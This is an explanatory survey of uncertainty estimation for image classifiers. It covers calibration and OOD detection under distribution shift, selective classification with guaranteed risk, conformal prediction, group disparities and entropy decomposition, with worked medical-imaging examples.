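Full-spectrum evaluation makes OOD tests more realistic by adding altered images of known classes to the inputs a detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues, for example, added corrupted and restyled images to their ImageNet test. This kind of evaluation penalises detectors for flagging harmless changes, but it also rewards them for accepting altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues also test many kinds of shift, but they judge detectors by whether they reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

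*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes joint testing on in-distribution and OOD inputs as more realistic than separate tests but under-explored. A joint test must also specify the proportion of OOD inputs, because it can change which score looks best. Xia and Bouganis note that the AUROC for separating correct predictions from everything the system should reject is a weighted average of the AUROCs for separating them from errors and from OOD inputs. Their ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of in-distribution images. Based on their average results across OOD datasets, the MSP has an AUROC of 0.906 and energy has 0.857 when 10% of inputs are OOD. Energy has the higher AUROC only when more than about 60% of inputs are OOD.

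## How does uncertainty estimation relate to robustness?

Robustness prevents errors, while uncertainty estimation only indicates when they are likely. A model that is not robust can therefore still give reliable uncertainty estimates, and a robust model can be overconfident.

Suppose two skin-lesion classifiers each classify 90% of sharp images correctly, with an average confidence of 90%. On blurred images, the first is right 55% of the time, with an average confidence of 55%. The second is right 80% of the time, but its average confidence is 95%. The second is more robust, since it makes 20 errors per 100 blurred images instead of 45. But a clinic that relied on its confidence would expect only five errors, and a rule that refers low-confidence images would probably miss most of the 20.

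### How researchers test robustness

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, consists of ImageNet's validation images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Studies use 15 to 19 types of corruption. Each type comes in five severities, so researchers can plot accuracy and calibration against the size of the shift. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from smaller images.

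Other tests use natural shifts. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original method, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use. In one, Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that findings on artificial corruptions don't always hold for realistic shifts.

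An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier misclassify it. Researchers either limit the size of the change and report the classifier's accuracy under attack, or measure the smallest change that alters each prediction. The worst change depends on the model, so no fixed set of images can test every model equally hard.

### Calibration on corrupted images

An early large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities, which made 80 altered versions of each test set. These are the ECEs across the 80 versions:

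| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method tested became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption of the test sets became more severe. Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruptions but much less well for severe ones.

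A temperature chosen on sharp images can leave a network overconfident on blurred ones. Suppose a two-class network gives every sharp image a gap of 4 between its logits, which means a confidence of 98%, and is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the confidence to 90%. Blur then shrinks the gap to 3 and cuts accuracy to 60%. The confidence is now 95% without scaling and 84% with it, which is still 24 points too high. The blurred images need a temperature of about 7.4, but the developers had only sharp images when they chose 1.82. Conformal prediction also depends on held-out data, and its standard form failed on ImageNet-C in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026).

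An ensemble can adjust its confidence to each image, because its members may agree on a sharp photograph and disagree on a corrupted one. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy corruption, so network size does not explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

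The results were less clear for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of the model's input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's, although the ensemble had a better Brier score. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085.

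Stochastic variational inference learns a distribution for each network parameter instead of a single value. It was the best method on heavily shifted handwritten digits, with by far the best Brier score, although it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits. Attempts to get it to work well on larger datasets such as ImageNet failed.

### Newer models

Calibration worsens more slowly in some later models. When Minderer and colleagues tested their 180 classifiers on ImageNet-C, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers kept their calibration better than the other families. Smaller models were slightly better calibrated than larger ones on ordinary images, but in most families this reversed as corruption increased.

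Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures that were best calibrated on ImageNet tended to be best calibrated on natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on familiar data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. The two findings are compatible, because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of improving the calibration of one network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Switching to a better network may improve calibration on shifted data too, even if a correction fitted to familiar data doesn't.

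Differences in accuracy may matter more than differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of a network in a system that can decline to answer. One version had an error rate eight percentage points lower than the other but an expected calibration error 0.009 higher. That version was the better choice at every abstention rate up to 70%.

Some of the newest models have a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones. Hekler and colleagues found this in the models that were underconfident on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of these models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

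A model that is underconfident on clean images can appear better calibrated on corrupted ones, mostly because its underconfidence offsets a second error: its confidence falls less than its accuracy. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on clean images, with an average confidence of 75%, and 70% of the time on corrupted images, with an average confidence of 69%. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, although the model makes twice as many errors. Temperature scaling that raised confidence by ten points would correct the gap on clean images but make the model about nine points overconfident on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found this kind of harm in EVA, a pretrained transformer, where temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption severities.

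The pattern did not hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several networks on skin lesion images and corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all of the networks, including the newer designs. They suspect that the stability on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the architecture.

### Which methods hold up under real shifts?

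Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with data that included mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of wild animals. The distribution shifts included new scanners, staining methods and locations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the researchers used.

Ensembles also helped consistently. The best approach was to fit a temperature to each member before averaging the predictions. Fitting one temperature after averaging often gave better calibration on familiar data but was worse on shifted data.

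Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding photographs of textures to the held-out data, equal to about 10% of its size, before fitting the temperature. This worked even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. The textures probably help by making the model less confident in general, which would also explain why calibration on familiar data sometimes got worse. In ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse.

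Other recent results are mixed. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty but list calibration under shift as an open problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, one model had an ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and temperature scaling barely changed it, to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. For models that label every pixel, *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that ensembles often had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images, but in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), ensembles improved the labels without reliably correcting the confidence.

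How much a network's confidence falls under distribution shift also depends on the type of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares image corruption with unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. The severity of each corruption was set to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as the new subtypes did. Confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on average under corruption, but by only 9.9 under the new subtypes. The drop in confidence was therefore a much weaker warning sign of the errors caused by new subtypes.

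### Where the aims conflict

A model's features cannot be used to detect a change that does not affect them. For example, if a network learns features that are exactly the same for a sharp image and a blurred copy, its predictions are fully robust to blur, but any score based on those features has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling blurred images from sharp ones.

Li and colleagues point out that developers deliberately build in this kind of insensitivity. Convolutional networks respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, and data augmentation teaches a network to ignore other changes. Using the same network's predictions to detect such changes conflicts with training it to ignore them. To detect that a clinic has changed its camera, an engineer needs a separate detector, such as an image-quality check that doesn't share the classifier's features.

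Conversely, training a model to detect new classes can make it less robust. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by over 10%, and also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs.

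Changes that improve accuracy can likewise worsen detection. Ray tested a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their average. The penalty made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate but lowered its average AUROC for separating in-distribution from OOD images from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray argues that tight clusters distort the feature differences that a distance score depends on. The effect is small and was measured on a single type of network, so it is weaker evidence of a conflict between accuracy and detection than the result for outlier exposure.

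### Training that can help both

Data augmentation can improve both robustness and calibration. AugMix, a method from 2020, combines several randomly altered copies of each training image and trains the network to make similar predictions for them. It made networks more accurate on corrupted images and better calibrated. Developers can also alter the held-out images before fitting a temperature, but Roschewitz and colleagues note that this helps only as far as the alterations resemble the shifts that occur in deployment.

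Combining methods that each lower confidence can lower it too much. On ImageNet-C, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured an ECE of 10.7% for an ordinary network and 8.1% for one trained with label smoothing. Ensembling five networks reduced the ECE to 4.2% for ordinary networks but only to 4.7% for those trained with label smoothing.

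### Calibration across several domains

Calibration may also reveal whether a model will be robust. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that gives each patient in a group a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on a spurious feature, one whose link with illness varies between hospitals.

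Suppose that half the patients in every hospital are ill, and that technicians sometimes mark X-rays. The presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients in hospital A and 70% in hospital B. A model that uses only the mark could assign 80% confidence to every prediction. If the hospitals are equally large, this is calibrated on the combined data, but it is too low in A and too high in B. A second model that uses only a shadow on the lung, which matches the diagnosis for 75% of patients in both hospitals, can be calibrated in both. If the mark matches the diagnosis for only 20% of patients in hospital C, the first model's accuracy drops to 20% there, while the second model's stays at 75%.

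Multi-domain calibration is multicalibration in which the groups, or domains, are sources of data such as hospitals or countries. A model that always predicts 50% can satisfy it, so developers must also require accuracy.

A classifier that uses several spurious features might still be calibrated on a few domains if the features' effects happen to cancel out in each one. Wald and colleagues proved a limit to this for linear classifiers whose features follow bell curves within each class. If there are d spurious features, a classifier calibrated on more than 2d training domains must ignore them all, except in rare special cases. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the researchers present it as a motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

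They tested three ways to use the idea:

1. Among models that are accurate enough, choose the one with the lowest average ECE across the training domains.
2. Fit isotonic regression so that the squared error in the worst domain is as low as possible.
3. Add the calibration error in each domain to the training loss, a method that they call CLOvE.

The last two gave these accuracies on WILDS datasets, starting from ordinary training:

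| Dataset | Original model | Isotonic regression | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours at an unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| FMoW, land use in the worst unseen region | 32.6% | 37.2% | 44.2% |

Recalibration can change a two-class model's accuracy because it may move a score across 50%. The FMoW result is more convincing than the Camelyon17 result because the original model's accuracy on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the four training runs, which is larger than the improvement.

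For the first method, Wald and colleagues trained hundreds of models on digits whose colour predicts the label in the training data but is misleading in the test data. Models with lower average ECE on the training domains tended to be more accurate on the test data (correlation −0.92). Colour is the only spurious feature in this dataset, so the relationship may be weaker on other datasets.

Despite these results, ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. The model that relied on the X-ray mark was calibrated on the combined data, and that calibration hid its weakness.

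### Inputs that are easy to attack

Qin and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence is least reliable on the images that are easiest to attack. For each test image, they found the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and measured each group's ECE on the original images.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks were most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, and their ECE was close to zero on the hardest. This is probably because easily attacked images lie near the boundary between two classes, where a network should be unsure but often isn't. The same trend appeared on ImageNet, except that the networks were fairly well calibrated on the most easily attacked group.

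The researchers used this finding to develop AR-AdaLS, a form of label smoothing that groups training images by how easy they are to attack and adjusts the smoothing for each group. If the network is overconfident on held-out images that are similarly easy to attack, the method softens the group's labels further. On CIFAR-10-C, this lowered the ECE from 16.7% to 6.4%, about the same as an ensemble of five ordinary networks. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble was clearly better.

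On CIFAR-100-C, a version of AR-AdaLS improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 18.2% to 13.2%, but accuracy stayed at about 52%. Qin and colleagues did not report how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters because ordinary label smoothing can make that separation worse.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has many new images but few confirmed diagnoses. If its diagnostic model were still calibrated on these images, the model's average confidence would equal its accuracy, so the hospital could estimate the accuracy without labels. Under distribution shift, such as a change of scanner, this estimate is usually too high.

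Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled, familiar images.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these images with a confidence above it equals the accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new images as the share that scores above the same threshold.

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 familiar images correctly, the threshold is the confidence score that 900 of the 1,000 images exceed. If 780 of 1,000 new images exceed that score, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

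Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues described in the same year, uses several models. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line (after a standard rescaling of the percentages). In those cases, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so anyone can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. For example, ignoring the rescaling, if agreement on new images is 0.9 times agreement on familiar images, minus 0.1, then a model that is 90% accurate on familiar images should be about 71% accurate on the new ones.

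Neither method can work for every shift. The same new images could have different true labels without changing the models' outputs, so no estimate based only on those outputs could be right in both cases. In hospital C, however many models were used, if they all relied on the X-ray mark they would make the same predictions with 80% confidence but be right only 20% of the time. The results for unfamiliar subtypes suggest a milder version of this problem. An estimate that correctly inferred the loss of accuracy from the drop in confidence under corruption would detect only about 57% of an equal loss under new subtypes.

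Large benchmarks have also rarely tested confidence measures on their own as general predictors of robustness, according to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026).

### Attacks on the confidence score

An attacker can target a classifier's confidence score instead of its label. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies such attacks. Suppose a clinic accepts predictions with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to dermatologists, and the classifier wrongly labels a melanoma "benign" with 74% confidence. A small change to the image that raises the confidence to 95% leaves the label the same but stops the case from reaching a dermatologist. An attacker could also lower the confidence of many correct predictions and overwhelm the dermatologists with unnecessary reviews. Neither attack changes the classifier's accuracy, so a test that measures only accuracy under attack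 would not detect the problem. OOD detectors have the same weakness, since a change to the input may make an unfamiliar image score as familiar.

Qin and colleagues note that many proposed adversarial defences were later defeated by attacks designed around them. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Testing a defence therefore means little unless the attacker knows how the defence works and can target the confidence score as well as the label.

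Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, has remained effective longer than most defences, but it usually protects best against attacks like those used in training and often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. One variant teaches the network to give attacked images low confidence, so that a system can reject them. This does not necessarily improve calibration on ordinary images, where Qin and colleagues found that the variant had a slightly lower ECE than standard training on CIFAR-10 (2.4% versus 2.5%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (8.0% versus 6.1%).

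## How is a confidence score turned into a decision with a guarantee?

A team that wants a classifier to decline uncertain cases must choose a threshold for its confidence score. It can calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, which requires calibrated probabilities. It can also choose a threshold that meets a target error rate on held-out examples, which requires only a score that ranks predictions well. The second approach can come with a guarantee if new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

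### Thresholds from costs and from data

Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error. Chow's rule then accepts an answer if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. Model B gives 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.90 to its three wrong ones, so the rule, applied to these scores, accepts all ten. If the team instead picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on those labelled answers, it chooses a value between 0.90 and 0.99 and rejects only the three errors. Model A's calibrated confidence is always 0.70, so both approaches reject all its answers.

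The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning library, calls the search for the threshold with the lowest loss "empirical thresholding" and notes that the probabilities only need to rank examples correctly. A team with one fixed policy and enough labelled examples can therefore skip calibration.

Calibration is more useful when costs change, because the team can recalculate the threshold without searching for it again. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), false positives are four times as costly as false negatives, so the threshold for a positive prediction is 0.8. If the costs become equal, the threshold drops to 0.5. When costs differ between patients, each patient needs a different threshold.

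### A guaranteed error rate

If a team picks the threshold at which 5% of the accepted held-out answers are wrong, the true selective risk may easily be above 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure that leaves a margin for chance, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR):

1. Choose a target risk r* and a failure probability δ.
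2. Sort m held-out examples by confidence.
3. Accept the more confident half and count the errors.
4. Calculate an upper limit b on the true selective risk.
5. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat steps 3 to 5, halving the range of possible thresholds each time, for k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds in total.
6. Return the last threshold and its limit.

If e of the n accepted answers are wrong, b is the solution of

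Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / k

The left side is the binomial probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true risk is b. If the true risk were higher, so few errors would be even less likely. Dividing δ by k accounts for the k thresholds that the search tests.

For example, with 1,000 held-out images, a target of 5% and a δ of 5%, the search takes ten rounds and each limit has a 0.5% chance of failing. The first four rounds might go as follows:

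| Images accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Upper limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | Accept more |
| 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | Accept more |
| 875 | 40 | 4.6% | 6.7% | Accept fewer |
| 812 | 27 | 3.3% | 5.3% | Accept fewer |

If the search ends at 780 images with 23 errors, the limit is 4.9%. The team can then expect to answer about 78% of new images and can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below 5%.

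Geifman and El-Yaniv applied SGR to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and a δ of 0.001. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. With a target error rate of 2%, the network answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the top class counted, coverage at the same target fell to 26%.

The limit holds for any confidence score, but a score that ranks predictions poorly reduces coverage. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was 10% with the MSP and more than 20% with a score based on dropout.

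A weakness of the proof is that it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, even though the search chooses it from earlier results on the same examples. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two stricter options. A team can divide δ by the total number of candidate thresholds, or it can avoid this correction by choosing one threshold on some of the examples and testing it on the rest.

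### Sets of labels instead of a refusal

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The split version works as follows:

1. Train the classifier, and set aside n labelled examples that it has not seen.
2. Choose a score that is higher when a label fits an input worse, such as one minus the label's probability.
3. Calculate the score of the true label for each of the n examples.
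4. Let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores.
5. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most q.

Suppose α is 20% and nine held-out lesions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.40, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth smallest score, 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The lesion from the introduction, with probabilities of 0.74 for benign, 0.16 for atypical mole and 0.10 for melanoma, gets the set "benign or atypical mole".

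The guarantee requires only that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new lesion's true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true label only if that label's score is above the eighth smallest of the other nine, which puts it in ninth or tenth place. The chance of this is 2/10, so the set contains the true label 80% of the time. In general, coverage (here, the share of sets that contain the true label) is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

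This probability averages over both new lesions and the held-out samples that the team might have drawn. The threshold's true coverage varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for nine held-out examples and about 1.3 points for 1,000. SGR's guarantee instead holds with high probability for the specific threshold that the team chose.

### An average guarantee

Like calibration, conformal coverage holds on average and not for each input. Calibration averages over predictions with the same confidence, while conformal coverage averages over all inputs together. Suppose half of all lesions get a single label that is right 70% of the time, and the other half get three labels that include the true one 90% of the time. Overall coverage is then 80%, but a doctor who assumed that a single label is right 80% of the time would be too confident.

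Coverage also does not measure discrimination. If a team gives each of seven labels a random score and sets α to 20%, the sets still contain the true label 80% of the time, but they hold 5.6 labels on average. A more informative score makes the sets smaller.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a drug. The intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data. When features such as blood pressure vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient. This is because the held-out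 data almost never contain an identical patient, so they cannot rule out an unusual outcome for that patient.

Barber and colleagues then asked for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size. Guarantees for a limited list of groups, such as those multicalibration gives, are more practical.

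### Controlling other kinds of error

A missed label is not always the right measure of harm. In a scan, finding 95% of a tumour's pixels is better than finding none, although both results are incomplete. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal guarantee to any bounded loss that never increases as a setting λ becomes more cautious. If R(λ) is the average loss on n held-out examples and B is the largest possible loss, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

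n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the largest possible loss on the new example. A similar exchangeability argument then shows that the expected loss on that example is at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. With 1,000 held-out images, the formula requires an average miss rate of at most 9.91% on those images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate on new images was 9.87%.

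Selective risk does not meet the condition, because a higher threshold can reject correct answers and keep a confident error. Generalised risk, the share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong, never rises with the threshold, so the method can control it directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the method can fail almost completely for losses that can rise as λ becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses when the chosen setting is stable, meaning that adding one example has little effect on the loss.

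### What breaks when the data change

Under distribution shift, new examples are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured the loss of coverage on ImageNet-C and on iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras. The target was 90%:

| Test data | No correction | Estimated density ratios | Correia and Louizos's weights | Labels per set needed for 90% |
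|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.2% | 52 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% | 11 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 80 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 339 |

The last column shows the average set size when the researchers had labelled images from the shifted data. At severity 5, the sets would need to include a third of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so even a valid guarantee would be of little use.

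Some shifts barely change coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports changes of less than one percentage point on two text datasets from WILDS. But new classes always reduce coverage, because a set drawn from the known labels cannot contain the true one. If 10% of inputs belong to new classes, sets with 90% coverage on known classes cover only 81% of all inputs.

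**Weighted conformal prediction** gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new data. Suppose lesions like the two highest-scoring ones in the earlier example are three times as common, relative to the others, in a new clinic. Giving each of those two examples triple weight raises q from 0.85 to 0.95, which adds melanoma to the set for the introductory lesion. The ideal weight is an input's density in the new data divided by its density in the old data. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the guarantee holds only under covariate shift and requires an accurate estimate of this ratio.

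The estimated ratios in the table recovered only part of the lost coverage. Correia and Louizos instead chose weights using unlabelled images from the new data. They calculated how the scores would be distributed if the model's probabilities were exactly right, and how they would be distributed if the labels were random. The true scores usually lie between these extremes, so the researchers adjusted the weights to reduce an upper bound on the coverage gap, calculated from both extremes. Under mild shifts, the resulting sets were often larger than necessary. At severity 1, they held 29 labels on average when 11 would have been enough.

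Another problem is that a few held-out examples determine the threshold when the density ratio is very large. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights while estimating them and raise the coverage target slightly to make up for the bias. They prove that the number of examples this requires doesn't depend on how extreme the true ratio is.

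**Adaptive conformal inference**, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after each outcome:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

Here e_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever the data. This bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions.

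*Green SARC* (2026) describes a system for limiting the costs of AI agents. A fixed threshold set on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%, so the system was too cautious and rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version brought coverage back to 90.0%.

The adaptive method requires the true outcome after each prediction, which a clinic may never get for lesions it doesn't biopsy. Its guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time, so excessive coverage in one month can offset poor coverage in another.

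Enforcing that average can make the prediction sets worse when the data are stable. Over 10,000 independent predictions, even perfect 90% sets would miss 1,000 true labels, give or take about 30. A method that keeps the total much closer to 1,000 must sometimes make its sets larger or smaller than they should be. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that limiting how far the miss rate deviates from its target over T predictions need not worsen the rate at which coverage errors accumulate, provided the limit shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Tighter limits do worsen that rate, including the limit for the adaptive method with a constant step. Their own algorithm uses ordinary split conformal prediction and intervenes only when it would otherwise break the limit.

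### One threshold for different groups

A guarantee for the whole population can hold even when results are worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, applied a single threshold to classifiers on five image and text datasets. As the classifiers answered fewer inputs, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group rose less than in the others or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, where the classifiers identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell.

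Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which equals its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. If the classifier answers everything, its accuracy is 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second. They proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

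Training to minimise the worst group's loss made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy too. This training requires group labels.

Changing the confidence score is less reliable. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. The tests used the gap between the top two logits as the score and aimed to answer 80% of images. The share of images answered in the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Using the maximum logit instead reduced this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall selective risk by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in six contexts, the maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. For one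 model, adding random noise to the original score gave a better trade-off between equal coverage and accuracy.

A team that knows each input's group can run SGR separately for each one, but small groups provide too little evidence for a tight limit on the error rate. With the 0.5% failure probability used in each round of the earlier example, 50 accepted images with no errors give an upper limit of 10%. A limit below 5% would require at least 104 accepted images, all classified correctly.

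## Can one uncertainty estimate serve every task?

In large comparisons, no single uncertainty estimate has been best at every task. Few scores predict errors better than a plain network's maximum softmax probability, but others are better at detecting new classes. In practice, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous inputs, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliar ones, mostly rise and fall together. This limits the benefit of estimating the two separately, which many researchers hoped would solve the problem.

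### The entropy decomposition

If the split worked, each task could use the part it needs. A detector of new diseases could use the epistemic part and so ignore lesions that merely resemble two known conditions. Developers could ask for labels only where a label would improve the model. Error prediction would use the total, because a model can be wrong for either reason.

The introduction described the usual calculation for an ensemble. With M members, the formula is

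H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

Here p_m is the prediction of member m, p̄ is the average prediction and H is the entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much knowing which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the label. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this formula as standard in active learning, selective prediction and OOD detection.

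Suppose one member gives a lesion a 90% probability of being benign and the other gives it 50%:

1. The average prediction is 70% benign and 30% malignant, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. This is the total.
2. The members' own entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit. Their mean, 0.73 bits, is the aleatoric part.
3. The difference, 0.15 bits, is the epistemic part.

Hofman and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which the epistemic part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between each member's prediction and p̄. Here the divergences are 0.17 and 0.13 bits, which again average 0.15.

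According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information has some awkward properties, such as not being highest under complete ignorance. If every melanoma probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, whereas two ensemble members that are certain of opposite answers give 1 bit.

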